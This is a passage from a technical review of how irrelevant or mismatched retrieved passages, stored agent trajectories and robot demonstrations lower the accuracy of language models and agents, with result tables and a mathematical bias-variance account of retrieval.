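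To find out what makes a passage distracting, the researchers had a language model write several kinds. Some covered a related topic without answering the question. Others included a wrong answer but placed it in a hypothetical situation, denied it or presented it as uncertain. On average, passages with uncertain claims were the most distracting, and passages on a related topic were the least. This suggests that a wrong answer to the question is more distracting than a related topic alone.

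The disclaimers did little to protect small models. One question asked which film features the song "On the Road Again" (*Honeysuckle Rose*). A written passage stated that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon 3 with 3 billion parameters answered with that film, although another passage in the prompt supported the correct answer. The first passage's distracting effect was 1.00 for this model and 0.04 for the largest Llama.

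Yoran and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because random passages harmed Llama 2 more than low-ranked ones did. But the low-ranked passages sometimes contained useful information, which could offset the distraction, and on two of the five question sets they raised the score above the baseline. Llama 2 also had no instruction for dealing with a useless passage, while the newer models could abstain, so the newer models' advantage with random text may come partly from the prompt.

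A datastore from a neighbouring field could therefore mislead a model more than one from a distant field. Suppose a customer asks how long to hold the power button to restart a tablet. A medicine leaflet contains no plausible answer, but a manual for another company's tablet may say ten seconds when the right answer is thirty. This difference between fields is an inference, since all the retrieved passages in the study came from Wikipedia.

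Amiraz and colleagues also used highly distracting passages for fine-tuning. They took 800 questions from Natural Questions and gave each one five passages. In half the inputs, one passage was relevant and four were distracting, and in the other half all five were distracting. When the test passages contained no answer, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters improved from 12.8 to 32.0 percent on Natural Questions and from 39.8 to 68.9 percent on TriviaQA, a quiz collection it hadn't trained on.

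The model must have known many of these answers already, because 800 training questions could hardly have taught them. But the paper reports no scores for the model without passages, so we can't tell how much the irrelevant passages still hurt its accuracy. The training may also have taught the model to guess more often instead of abstaining. When the passages did contain the answer, the model scored 59.8 percent on Natural Questions, slightly below the 62.4 percent it scored after training with ordinary retrieved passages.

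### Corpora from other fields

The evidence so far concerns bad passages from a suitable source. *RAG in the Wild* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens that mixes many sources, including Wikipedia, medical papers, computer code, books and general web pages. Each model answered questions from six collections, with no indication of which source suited each question, and received the five closest passages.

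The table gives percent accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects. In each pair, the first figure is without retrieval and the second is with it.

| Model | Science and technology | Social sciences | Humanities | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 38.8 → 47.7 | 54.4 → 64.4 | 44.4 → 47.8 | 56.3 → 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 47.2 → 53.3 | 59.8 → 70.2 | 49.2 → 53.0 | 57.8 → 70.2 |
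| Qwen3, 8 billion | 67.7 → 69.9 | 79.0 → 80.7 | 59.8 → 61.8 | 75.0 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 78.5 → 80.3 | 85.6 → 85.1 | 70.1 → 70.5 | 82.4 → 82.7 |
| GPT-4o | 77.3 → 77.5 | 90.0 → 89.1 | 80.6 → 79.6 | 86.7 → 86.7 |

Retrieval greatly helped the small models but barely helped the larger ones, which gained clearly mainly on SimpleQA, a collection of questions about obscure facts. The largest loss on MMLU was 1.4 points, for GPT-4o mini in the humanities.

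The harm is far smaller than in translation, probably for two reasons. First, the mixed datastore usually included a suitable source, as it did when Khandelwal and colleagues combined news with five specialist domains. Second, the questions were multiple-choice, so a passage could mislead the model only if it favoured a wrong option.

No single source was best for all questions. For Llama 3.1, the share of questions it answered correctly only with a particular source ranged from 8 to 39 percent. Some of these successes may be luck, since a model guessing among four options will sometimes be right with only one source. Still, the figures suggest that choosing the right source for each question would help.

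Xu and colleagues tried to get this benefit by having Qwen3 models choose which source to search. This often gave worse results than searching every source, and sometimes worse than no retrieval. Step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly, and larger models did no better. A wrong choice limits the search to an unsuitable source, which recreates the mismatch that the mixed datastore avoided.

*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) compares sources more directly. It tested five open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on ten sets of biomedical questions. The tests combined four retrieval methods with four collections, some for experts and some for lay readers. Retrieval typically changed scores by no more than one or two points. Expert and lay collections gave similar results in most settings, and retrieving more than five passages added little.

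In these tests, the less suitable collection did little harm, but even the more suitable one didn't help much. The models may have already known the answers or failed to use the passages. A lay collection may also contain much of the medical knowledge the questions require, so it is a milder mismatch than software manuals would be.

Retrieval can reduce answer quality even when the collection comes from the right field. In *Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?*, Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues (2025) found that four open models answered better without retrieval from a domain-specific collection than with it.

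None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer models know more, so they probably need retrieval for fewer questions, and misleading passages can spoil more answers that they would otherwise get right. They may also be better at recognizing a useless passage. The more recent Gemini 3.8 Flash still followed many false captions in Basavaraj and Chandel's test, but those captions were deliberately misleading and contradicted a picture.

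### Evidence that models fail to use

A model can also answer wrongly when a passage contains the right answer. Lee and colleagues divided questions by whether the retrieved passages included the correct answer. When the passages included it, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered 79 percent of questions correctly on Natural Questions, 73 percent on HotpotQA and 71 percent on SciQ, a set of science questions. The models in Amiraz and colleagues' test scored 79 to 84 percent with a single relevant passage and no distracting passages.

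The remaining errors don't all mean that the model ignored the evidence. It may have misread the passage, or given a correct answer in words that the scoring didn't recognize. But the figures show that finding the right passage isn't enough, which may be one reason reranking brought only marginal improvements in Xu and colleagues' study.

When the passages didn't contain the answer, Llama 3 scored only 15 to 20 percent. It is unclear how much the passages lowered the score, because the paper gives no scores without passages, and questions for which retrieval doesn't find the answer are probably harder than the rest.

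Lee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to useful and useless passages. Neurons are the individual units in the layers that process each token separately. For about 400 HotpotQA questions, they compared each neuron's activity with the question alone to its activity with a passage added. They then estimated how much the change in activity affected the output, using integrated gradients, the method Li and colleagues had applied to captions.

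The first search found 7,380 neurons that were influential with relevant passages and 7,036 that were influential with irrelevant ones, with 6,240 neurons in both groups. Llama 3 thus seems to process relevant and irrelevant passages with mostly the same neurons, which would make it hard to switch off its response to irrelevant passages without also affecting its response to relevant ones.

A stricter selection kept 100 neurons specific to relevant passages, 100 specific to irrelevant ones and 30 that responded to both. The neurons for relevant passages were concentrated in the middle of the network, especially around layer 15 of 32, and the other two groups near the end, in layers 29 to 31. The irrelevant passages in this search had a relevance score of zero, so the results may not apply to the near-misses that Amiraz and colleagues found most distracting.

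Lee and colleagues used these locations to train the model in two stages. In the first, they changed only the neurons specific to irrelevant passages, so that the model would stop without answering when the passages were useless. In the second, they changed all three groups of neurons and the three late layers that contained most of the neurons for irrelevant and mixed passages. This stage taught the model to summarize the relevant information. The table gives average accuracy on five question sets.

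| Training | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 62.1 |
| Learning to stop only | 61.2 |
| Learning to summarize only | 66.4 |
| Both stages | 68.5 |
| Both stages, but changing only the late layers in the second | 68.2 |
| Both stages, with the layers chosen from random neurons | 63.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same summaries | 62.3 |

The choice of layers made a difference of almost five points, while also changing the selected neurons in the second stage added only 0.3. These results are stronger evidence that the late layers are a good place to train than that a small set of neurons controls robustness. Even if training the late layers works well, the distraction may arise elsewhere in the model.

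Training the model only to stop made it slightly worse than no training. Lee and colleagues suggest that this training also suppressed useful evidence, since retrieved lists often mix relevant and irrelevant passages. Training the model to stop improved its answers only after it had also learned to extract the relevant parts.

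## Agents that reuse records of past tasks

Many agents keep records of finished tasks and look up similar ones when a new task arrives. Each record pairs a task with the actions an agent took, so it is an example to imitate, unlike the passages in the previous section. A bad record can do more damage than a bad sentence pair, because one wrong action changes the situation in which the agent chooses its next action, and the failed attempt may be added to the datastore.

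### Episodic memory

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call a store of past tasks an episodic memory. Semantic memory, by contrast, holds general knowledge about the world, and procedural memory holds rules for doing things. The agent retrieves the records of the past tasks most similar to the current one and puts them into its prompt.

In the simplest kind of memory, a record is a full trajectory. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, define this as the sequence of what the agent observed ($o$) and did ($a$) at each step:

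$$\tau=\langle(o_1,a_1),(o_2,a_2),\dots,(o_T,a_T)\rangle$$

Other memories hold corrected versions of trajectories, or general lessons drawn from many of them.

A household agent that has to heat an apple and put it in the fridge might retrieve a record of washing an apple and putting it in the fridge. The record shows how to pick up the apple and open the fridge, but an agent that follows every step will take the apple to the sink instead of the microwave.

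### Similar tasks, similar actions

Xiong and colleagues tested three agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini. The first writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, and it retrieved four records of past tasks for each new task. The second plans a car's path and retrieved one record per task. The third identifies attacks on internet-connected devices and retrieved three. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

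The researchers compared four rules for adding finished tasks to the agent's memory: storing nothing, storing everything, storing only the runs that a language model approved, and storing only the correct runs. For the last rule, they compared each result with the known answer in place of a human review. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| Added to the memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
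|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed memory) | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every run | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Runs a language model approved | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Correct runs only | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Storing everything made the first two agents perform worse than leaving the memory unchanged, although it gave them many more records to choose from. The health-records agent's accuracy more than doubled when it stored only correct runs. The study didn't test agents without a memory, so it can't show whether the agents that stored everything would have done better with no records at all.

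The researchers then measured how closely the agents followed their records. For the health-records agent, they calculated the similarity between the new question and the closest retrieved one, and used a plagiarism detector to compare the new code with the stored code. As the memory grew and closer matches became available, the two similarities rose together. Xiong and colleagues call this "experience following" and also found it in the other two agents, and in the driving agent when it ran on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

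Similar questions often need similar code, so even an agent that ignored its memory would show some of this correlation. An experiment that changed the contents of the records gives better evidence that they influence the agent.

### Errors that enter the memory

Suppose a user asks the health-records agent for a number of patients, and the agent writes code that counts hospital visits instead. If the agent stores this run, it may retrieve it for the next similar question, repeat the mistake, and store that run too. A later search then returns two records with the same mistake. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation.

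To measure it, the researchers gave the driving agent the same retrieved cases but replaced its stored paths with the correct ones. The corrected records gave better results from the start. With both the store-everything rule and the language model's check, the gap widened as the agent worked through more tasks. When the agent stored only correct runs, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own paths than with the corrected ones. In a separate test, they added random noise to the paths in the initial memory, and performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks.

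Correct records can be unhelpful too. Some of them repeatedly resembled new tasks, yet the agent's output stayed unlike the stored one, which Xiong and colleagues call misaligned experience replay. Their remedy judges a record by what happened when the agent used it. Once the agent has retrieved record $i$ more than $n$ times, the system deletes it if

$$\frac{1}{f_i}\sum_{m=1}^{f_i}\Phi_m\le\beta$$

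where $f_i$ is the number of retrievals, $\Phi_m$ is the quality of the agent's output on the $m$-th occasion and $\beta$ is a threshold. When the known answers supplied $\Phi$, deletion raised accuracy from 38.9 to 42.7 percent on health records and from 63.3 to 67.7 percent on network attacks. When a language model supplied it, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, partly because the model sometimes misjudged runs and removed good records.

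Misaligned replay resembles a domain mismatch, since the record looks suitable but isn't. However, when the output differs from the stored one, the agent has not copied the record, so the problem may be wasted space in the prompt more than over-reliance. The deletion rule also can't distinguish a bad record from a good one that the agent happened to retrieve for difficult tasks.

Xiong and colleagues also tested what happens when the kind of task changes. They sorted the health-records and driving tasks into three groups by similarity and presented one group after another. Results generally stayed close to those without the shift, and the driving agent that stored only correct runs did better. The mismatch is mild and temporary because records of the new group enter the memory as soon as the agent solves its first tasks from that group. The search can then retrieve these instead of the old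 records, much as it could find the right entries in a mixed translation datastore.

Mixing records from different tasks in one memory can hurt an agent's performance. *LifeMem* (2026) describes a retrieval system whose memory became so cluttered as it learned new tasks that it retrieved irrelevant trajectories and did worse on earlier tasks.

### Household tasks with records of other tasks

A mismatch between the memory and the test lasts only if the memory excludes the kind of task being tested. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) sets up this mismatch in two text-based simulations, ALFWorld, which has household tasks, and ScienceWorld, which has school science experiments. The paper divides the task types in each simulation into an easy group and a hard group. In ALFWorld, the easy tasks are moving an object, cleaning an object and putting it away,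 and looking at an object under a lamp. The hard tasks are heating or cooling an object and putting it away, and putting away two objects.

A scripted expert supplied the records. The agent was Ministral 3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It received the two closest records once, at the start of each task. The table gives the percentage of tasks it completed, averaged over three runs.

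| Records in the memory | ALFWorld, easy | ALFWorld, hard | ScienceWorld, easy | ScienceWorld, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.22 | 0.00 | 14.41 | 5.08 |
| Easy tasks | 47.27 | 11.48 | 43.53 | 12.24 |
| Hard tasks | 39.73 | 46.99 | 24.12 | 15.36 |
| All tasks | 53.42 | 48.09 | 44.31 | 21.88 |

On hard household tasks, the agent never succeeded without retrieval. It succeeded 48.09 percent of the time with records of all tasks and 11.48 percent with records of easy tasks only. The mismatch between easy records and hard tasks removed about three quarters of the gain from retrieval, but the agent still did better than it did without retrieval.

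Record quality can't explain the difference, because 97.5 percent of the easy ALFWorld records ended in success, compared with 62.2 percent of the hard ones. Adding records helped much more when they matched the task difficulty. Going from one record to four raised the score on hard tasks from 33.88 to 62.84 percent with hard-task records, but only from 5.47 to 7.11 percent with easy-task records.

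The reverse mismatch reduced performance much less in ALFWorld, where the agent still completed 39.73 percent of the easy tasks using hard-task records. Ferraz and colleagues point out that a hard task often contains the steps of an easy one. A record of heating an apple and putting it away also shows how to put an apple away, whereas no easy record shows how to heat one. Easy and hard tasks also share rooms, objects and commands, so they are more alike than medicine leaflets and software manuals.

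### What a baseline near zero hides

An agent that completes no tasks without records can't score lower with them, because a success rate can't fall below zero. If the agent follows easy-task records and goes to the sink every time it should use the microwave, it scores zero, the same as an agent that wanders around the kitchen. Ministral's result on hard ALFWorld tasks therefore shows that the easy records had some use, but doesn't rule out that they also did damage.

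The low baseline also makes any record look more useful. Without retrieval, the prompt listed the available commands but contained no worked example. Even an unsuitable record shows the agent how to phrase commands and take turns with the simulation, and this benefit can outweigh the harm from the wrong plan. Random translation examples had a similar benefit for Mistral.

Ferraz and colleagues also tested models that scored higher without records. Qwen 2.5-7B completed 22.95 percent of the hard ALFWorld tasks without records and 54.10 percent with two easy-task records. This is much better evidence that the records do no harm, because the score without them was high enough for a drop to show. But the researchers suspect that this model had seen ALFWorld or something close to it in training, in which case the records may mainly have helped it use what it had already learned.

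On the hard ScienceWorld tasks, the easy-task records caused some net harm. Five models other than Ministral completed a few of the 64 tasks without records, and all five did worse with two easy-task records. Their combined successes fell from 16 to 4. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the highest baseline of the five, fell from 9.4 to 4.7 percent, and with four easy-task records it completed none of the tasks. Each drop is only a few tasks, and the baselines were too low for any drop to be large.

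Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, show that retrieved records can do great harm when baseline performance is high. Their agents also worked in ALFWorld, but every prompt contained one worked example, even without retrieval. The researchers then added ten full records of successful tasks from an older collection, in which some commands were worded differently.

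| Model | No retrieved records | Ten old records | Same records, commands updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 72.4 | 20.1 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 87.3 | 69.4 | 88.1 |

The smaller model lost 52 percentage points. Updating the commands, which changed only 19 of 877 lines, turned the loss into a gain of almost 10 points. Cutting the records from about 15,000 tokens to 2,000 raised this model's score only to 23.1 percent, so their length was not the main problem. A newer commercial model, GPT-5.4 mini, fell from 78.4 to 59.7 percent with the old records. It failed 38 tasks that it had completed without them and completed 13 that it had failed without them.

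In this test, the records described the right kind of task, and only the form of the commands had changed. This is concept shift, as with *Tablet* and *Tablette*, because the same intended action now needs different words. The agents followed the outdated wording even though the prompt included a current example. This failure would not have been detectable if the baseline had been zero, as it was for Ministral.

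In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a memory of records from five sets of programming tasks and tested them on a sixth. Without a memory, GPT-5 mini completed 52.3 percent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. This rose to 53.4 percent with full trajectories in memory and 56.0 percent with short general lessons. But the trajectories lowered the score from 31.5 to 27.0 percent on tasks in a command-line environment and from 66.7 to 58.3 percent on machine learning research, though the second drop is a single task.

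The general lessons did not have this drawback on any of the six sets. Kim and colleagues produced them by having a model explain, without mentioning specific files or details, why a past attempt succeeded or failed. This left little for the agent to copy wrongly, and the benefit came mainly from habits such as checking the result before finishing.

### Training an agent with records in its input

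Ferraz and colleagues also fine-tuned Ministral on the easy tasks with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained one version without records and another with two retrieved records in every input. On hard ALFWorld tasks, the version trained without records completed 34.4 percent without retrieval and 67.2 percent when given hard-task records at test time. The version trained with records completed 88.5 percent when given hard-task records. On easy tasks, all three scores were between 97 and 99 percent.

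In semantic parsing, by contrast, training with similar examples had made a model worse at new structures. Differences between the tests probably explain the different results. Levy and colleagues' parser had to build structures that its examples didn't contain, whereas this agent received records of the task types missing from its training, so a habit of following records helped it. The agent also had to learn to adapt the records, because objects are in different places from one household to the next and it couldn't succeed by repeating a record word for word.

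Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the agent also learned to pick out the relevant actions from imperfect records. Outright failures can't have contributed much to this in ALFWorld, since they made up only 2.5 percent of the easy-task records.

The next table shows how the three versions did on hard tasks when the researchers changed only the memory. The scores are averages of three runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

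| Agent | Hard-task records | No records | Easy-task records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: not fine-tuned | 44.3 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| ALFWorld: fine-tuned without records | 68.3 | 31.1 | 29.5 |
| ALFWorld: fine-tuned with records | 91.8 | 30.6 | 41.5 |
| ScienceWorld: not fine-tuned | 20.3 | 4.7 | 15.6 |
| ScienceWorld: fine-tuned without records | 31.2 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| ScienceWorld: fine-tuned with records | 47.9 | 3.1 | 9.4 |

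In ALFWorld, the agent trained with records still benefited from records of easy tasks. It scored 41.5 percent with them, compared with 31 percent for either fine-tuned agent with an empty memory. Records of easy tasks made no clear difference for the agent trained without records.

In ScienceWorld, whether easy-task records hurt the agent depends on the baseline. The agent trained with records completed 9.4 percent of tasks with easy-task records and 3.1 percent with none. But the agent trained without records completed 14.6 percent with an empty memory. An operator who had only easy-task records would have done better to train and run the agent without any, although the uncertainty ranges for 9.4 and 14.6 percent overlap. Of five other models, three showed the same order, one showed the reverse and one had equal scores.

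Agents trained with records apparently stored less of the skill in their weights, just as the models that Samuel and colleagues trained with paraphrases stored fewer facts in theirs. The easy ScienceWorld tasks, such as melting a substance or finding a plant, also have little in common with hard ones, such as testing conductivity or working out how a plant inherits its traits. In ALFWorld, by contrast, cleaning an object and heating it differ mainly in one step.

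A record's relevance seemed to matter more than whether the attempt had succeeded. In another test, the agents received only their own first attempts at the hard tasks, all of which had failed in ALFWorld. The agent trained with records completed 60.7 percent of the hard tasks there, compared with 41.5 percent when it had nearly 1,750 mostly successful records of easy tasks. With both kinds, it completed 41.0 percent. The agent had room for just two records, so a success on an easy task may have displaced a more informative failure. The prompt also labeled each record as a success or a failure, so the agent may have relied more on a success at an easy task than on a failure at the relevant one.

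In ScienceWorld, by contrast, adding failed attempts to the hard-task records hurt the agent trained with records, lowering its score from 47.9 to 29.7 percent.

### Searching again at every step

An agent can also repeat the search before each action, using everything that has happened so far as the query. Records that suit the current step could then replace those that helped only at the beginning. In the tests without fine-tuning, repeating the search raised Ministral's score on easy ALFWorld tasks from 47.27 to 57.53 percent with two easy-task records. On hard tasks, it lowered the score from 11.48 to 6.56 percent with the same memory.

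Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the cause is "context churn". The agent's earlier actions stay in the prompt, but the records that led to them disappear, so the agent may lose the plan it was following. New records usually support a similar plan if they match the task, but mismatched records can suggest a different wrong plan after each search.

Repeated search also lets errors feed back into retrieval. Once the household agent has carried the apple to the sink, its history looks more like a cleaning task, so the next search will probably return more cleaning records. Nearest-neighbour translation has the same weakness, because a wrong word changes the next lookup. This study provides no direct experimental support for either explanation.

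The evidence for the effect is also limited. The drop from 11.48 to 6.56 percent is a difference of three tasks out of 61, and with four easy-task records, repeated search scored slightly higher than a single search (9.29 against 7.11 percent). Repeated search can lower scores even without a mismatch. With four records from a memory of all tasks, it lowered the score on hard ALFWorld tasks from 65.03 to 55.74 percent.

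### Robots with another task's demonstrations

Performance dropped most under mismatch in a test with a simulated robot arm. In *Similar Is Not Useful*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The model has 20 demonstrations for each task. At every step, it retrieves the four recorded frames that look most like the current view and takes them as input, along with the movements that followed. It had learned to use such frames by training on 12 tasks.

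The researchers replaced each task's demonstrations with those of another task. The success rate fell from 87.9 to 1.7 percent on the 12 training tasks and from 26.2 to 0.6 percent on eight new tasks. The wrong demonstrations never led to success in an episode where the right ones had failed.

These results show that the model depends on its demonstrations, but the study did not test it without any, so the results don't show that wrong demonstrations are worse than none. On the training tasks, the model might have stored the movements in its weights but followed the wrong demonstrations anyway, which would be over-reliance. Or it might never have stored them, because suitable demonstrations were always available in training. Removing the demonstrations would not show which explanation is right, because the model was trained with them and might fail just because they were missing.

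The average for the new tasks also includes five, out of eight, that the model failed every time even with the right demonstrations. The wrong demonstrations could not lower the score on those five, so only the other three tasks were informative. The success rate on those three was 70 percent.

An earlier version of the model succeeded in the same 4 of 40 episodes whether it had the right demonstrations or the wrong ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues note that this would happen if the model ignored its demonstrations, but also if it couldn't do these tasks. Equal scores near zero therefore don't prove that a model is robust to wrong demonstrations.

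The study also found that visual similarity is a poor guide to which demonstrations will help. The researchers ran the robot with 60 random sets of five demonstrations per task and estimated from the results how much each demonstration contributed to success. Across 19 tasks, the five most useful demonstrations by this measure gave a success rate of 66.4 percent in new episodes. The five that looked most like the starting scene gave 55.7 percent, and five random ones gave 55.5 percent.

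When the researchers mixed demonstrations from two tasks that looked different, the five most similar demonstrations all came from the right task. But for two other tasks, which took place in the same scene and differed only in their goal, selecting by similarity identified the right task no better than chance. Selecting from these two tasks' mixed demonstrations instead of from each task's own lowered success from 70.0 to 52.5 percent on one task and from 47.5 to 35.0 percent on the other.

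## A mathematical account of when retrieval hurts

Mismatched examples are usually less similar to the input than matched ones, and some of their outputs would also be wrong for it. Simplified mathematical models can separate the effects of these two differences.

Suppose the right answer for any number $x$ is $2x$. A system that doesn't know this rule has to answer for $x=1$ by averaging the answers of its two nearest stored examples. If the examples are at 0.9 and 1.1, their answers are 1.8 and 2.2, and the average is 2, which is right. If the examples are at 3 and 4, their answers are 6 and 8, and the average is 7 instead of 2.

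Every stored answer here is correct. The error comes from using answers for 3 and 4 as if they were answers for 1. A system that fitted a straight line through zero to the same examples would find a slope of 2 and answer correctly in both cases, so distance does harm only if the generator fails to correct for it.

Averaging more examples helps when the stored answers contain random errors. If each error has a variance of 1, the average of two answers has a variance of 0.5, and the average of four has 0.25. But averaging all four examples above gives 4.5, which is 2.5 too high. This bias raises the expected squared error from 0.5 with the two near examples to $2.5^2+0.25=6.5$ with all four, even though the variance is lower.

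### Retrieved texts as noisy examples

Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, analysed this trade-off for a simplified attention layer. The layer has to predict a number $y$ from a list of $d$ numbers, $x$:

$$y=x^\top\beta+\varepsilon$$

Here $\beta$ is a list of $d$ weights, $x^\top\beta$ is the dot product of the two lists, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The weights differ from task to task, so the layer must infer them from examples in its input. It receives $m$ ordinary examples with random inputs, and $n$ retrieved examples whose inputs lie near the query $x_q$:

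$$x_i^{\text{rag}}=x_q+r_i,\qquad y_i^{\text{rag}}=(x_i^{\text{rag}})^\top\beta+\varepsilon_i^{\text{rag}}$$

The offset $r_i$ is random, with variance $\delta^2$ in each dimension, and the noise $\varepsilon_i^{\text{rag}}$ has variance $\sigma^2_{\text{rag}}$. The retrieved examples have the same $\beta$ as the query, so they always follow the same rule, although they can be noisy or distant from the query.

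The layer's prediction is

$$\hat y=x_q^\top W\sum_{i=1}^{m+n}x_i\,y_i$$

where the sum covers both kinds of example and $W$ is a grid of learned numbers. In one dimension, $W$ is roughly 1 divided by the number of examples. The layer then multiplies each input by its answer, averages the products and multiplies the result by the query. This works for ordinary examples because their squared inputs average 1, which makes the average product about $\beta$. The layer trains only on ordinary examples.

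If the offsets are small and all retrieved examples are equally noisy, the expected squared error is at most of the order of

$$\sigma^2+\underbrace{\frac{dm}{(m+n)^2}\sigma^2+\frac{d^2n}{(m+n)^2}\sigma^2_{\text{rag}}}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\|\beta\|^2\left[\frac{d}{m}+d^2\left(\frac{n}{m+n}\right)^2\right]}_{\text{bias}^2}$$

The first $\sigma^2$ is noise in the correct answer, which no method can remove, and $\|\beta\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The bound leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the terms change with $n$ but not their exact sizes. The table gives the terms for one dimension, ten ordinary examples and equal noise in both kinds of example.

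| Retrieved examples | Variance, in units of $\sigma^2$ | Squared bias, in units of $\|\beta\|^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 90 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

In this model, retrieval lowers variance and raises bias. Hao and colleagues found the opposite for translation memories, but they measured variance between models trained on different data, not variance from noise in the examples, so the two results don't conflict.

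### Where the ceiling comes from

As $n$ grows, the variance disappears, but the squared bias levels off at about $d^2\|\beta\|^2$. Adding ordinary examples in proportion doesn't remove this bias. Guo and colleagues describe it as an intrinsic ceiling on how well a retrieval-augmented system can generalize.

Near this limit, retrieval makes the predictions much worse, although the name suggests a limit on how much retrieval can help. Suppose the rule is $y=2x$, the query is 2, and every retrieved example is also at exactly 2, with the correct answer 4. The product of each example's input and answer is 8, so the layer predicts $2\times8=16$ instead of 4. For a query of 1, the same calculation happens to give the right answer. In one dimension, the paper's exact formula gives a squared bias of about $10\beta^2$ when perfect neighbours far outnumber a large set of ordinary examples, compared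 with $\beta^2$ for always answering zero.

The layer fails because training fitted $W$ to inputs spread around zero, while retrieved inputs cluster around the query. The ceiling therefore comes from this layer and its training, and a generator that adjusted to the retrieved inputs wouldn't have it.

Guo and colleagues also derive the number of retrieved examples that gives the lowest error. This number doesn't grow with the number of ordinary examples, $m$, and the improvement over no retrieval shrinks as $1/m^2$. In their derivation, the best number is close to one when noise is low and $m$ is large. Real systems often benefit from more, as SmallCap did from four captions, so the result is more useful for showing that an optimum exists than for estimating its size.

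### Noise that grows with distance

The bound above assumes that all retrieved examples are equally good. In a second version, the variance of the offset grows with an example's rank $i$ in the search results, and the noise in its answer grows in proportion:

$$\delta_i^2=\gamma_2\,i^{\,q},\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{rag},i}=\gamma_1\sigma^2\delta_i^2$$

The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the scale, and $q$ sets how quickly quality declines. With $q=1$, the tenth result has ten times the offset variance and noise variance of the first. For large $n$, the bound on the variance part of the error changes as $n^{2q-1}$, so it falls if $q$ is below one half and grows without limit if $q$ is above one half. The bound on the squared bias grows as $n^{2q}$ for any $q$ above zero, so adding more distant examples eventually does harm even if quality declines slowly.

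A third version treats each stored answer as either fairly accurate or very noisy, and the probability that it is accurate falls with distance. This caps the noise, so the variance grows without limit only if $q$ is above 1. The bias is unchanged because it depends on where the examples lie, not on how noisy their answers are.

Lad and Hao (2026), in *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, show that much of this growth comes from weighting all examples equally. They compared the untrained attention layer with least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, under the same kind of noise. The layer's squared bias grew as $n^{2q}$ even when the retriever had found the right task, while the variance of least squares fell in proportion to $d/n$ for every $q$. In the opening example with neighbours at 3 and 4, the layer averages the products 18 and 32 to predict 25, and least squares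 predicts 2.

Simulations with 20 dimensions matched these growth rates. Lad and Hao also report that two reweighted versions of the layer stayed stable, but a stable layer can still be inaccurate. One version divides by the examples' squared similarities to the query, so for a query of 2 and a perfect neighbour at 2, its formula gives 1 instead of 4. Whether a trained attention layer would learn a better correction remains open.

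### Training examples and Wikipedia passages

Guo and colleagues tested their account on ATLAS and RAVEN, two question-answering models that use retrieved text. They gave each model 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and 1,000 from TriviaQA. The input contained up to 40 items, which were either solved questions from the training data or Wikipedia passages.

Retrieved items worked better than the same number of randomly chosen examples. The first few solved questions raised accuracy sharply, but accuracy fell beyond about 20 on Natural Questions or 10 on TriviaQA. Passages helped less at first, but accuracy kept rising slowly as more were added. With a fixed number of items, a mixture of solved questions and passages usually did best, and the best proportions varied with the model and the questions.

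Their explanation is that the training data contains only a few questions close to any new one, so later results are mostly noise. Wikipedia is much larger and has more relevant passages, although many of them don't contain the answer. The small collection in Malu and colleagues' Text-to-SQL test also had few close matches.

This supports the general idea that retrieval can run out of useful items, but it's a weak test of the equations. The theory uses distance-dependent noise to model open collections such as Wikipedia. In the experiments, however, the training data seemed to have this kind of noise, while Wikipedia seemed to have equal noise throughout. Guo and colleagues inferred this from the shape of the accuracy curves rather than measuring the noise. ATLAS had also trained with retrieved passages, so it may simply have been better at using many passages than many solved questions.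 The experiments also didn't include a collection from the wrong domain.

### When the datastore follows another rule

A leaflet that translates "tablet" as *Tablette* poses a different problem from a distant example, because the query needs a different translation of the same word. The numerical equivalent would be a query that follows $y=2x$ and a datastore that follows $y=3x$. Neighbours at 0.9 and 1.1 then have answers of 2.7 and 3.3, which average 3 rather than the correct 2. Retrieving more close neighbours only makes the prediction more stable around 3.

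Lad and Hao's analysis includes this case for a model that fits one line to $m$ examples of its own task and $n$ retrieved examples of another. The mismatch adds at least

$$\left(\frac{n}{m+n}\right)^2\Delta^2$$

to the expected squared error, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the two tasks' weights. With equal numbers of examples from $y=2x$ and $y=3x$, the fitted line is about $y=2.5x$, and the added error is $0.5^2\times1^2=0.25$. Least squares corrects for distance, but it can't correct for a changed rule.

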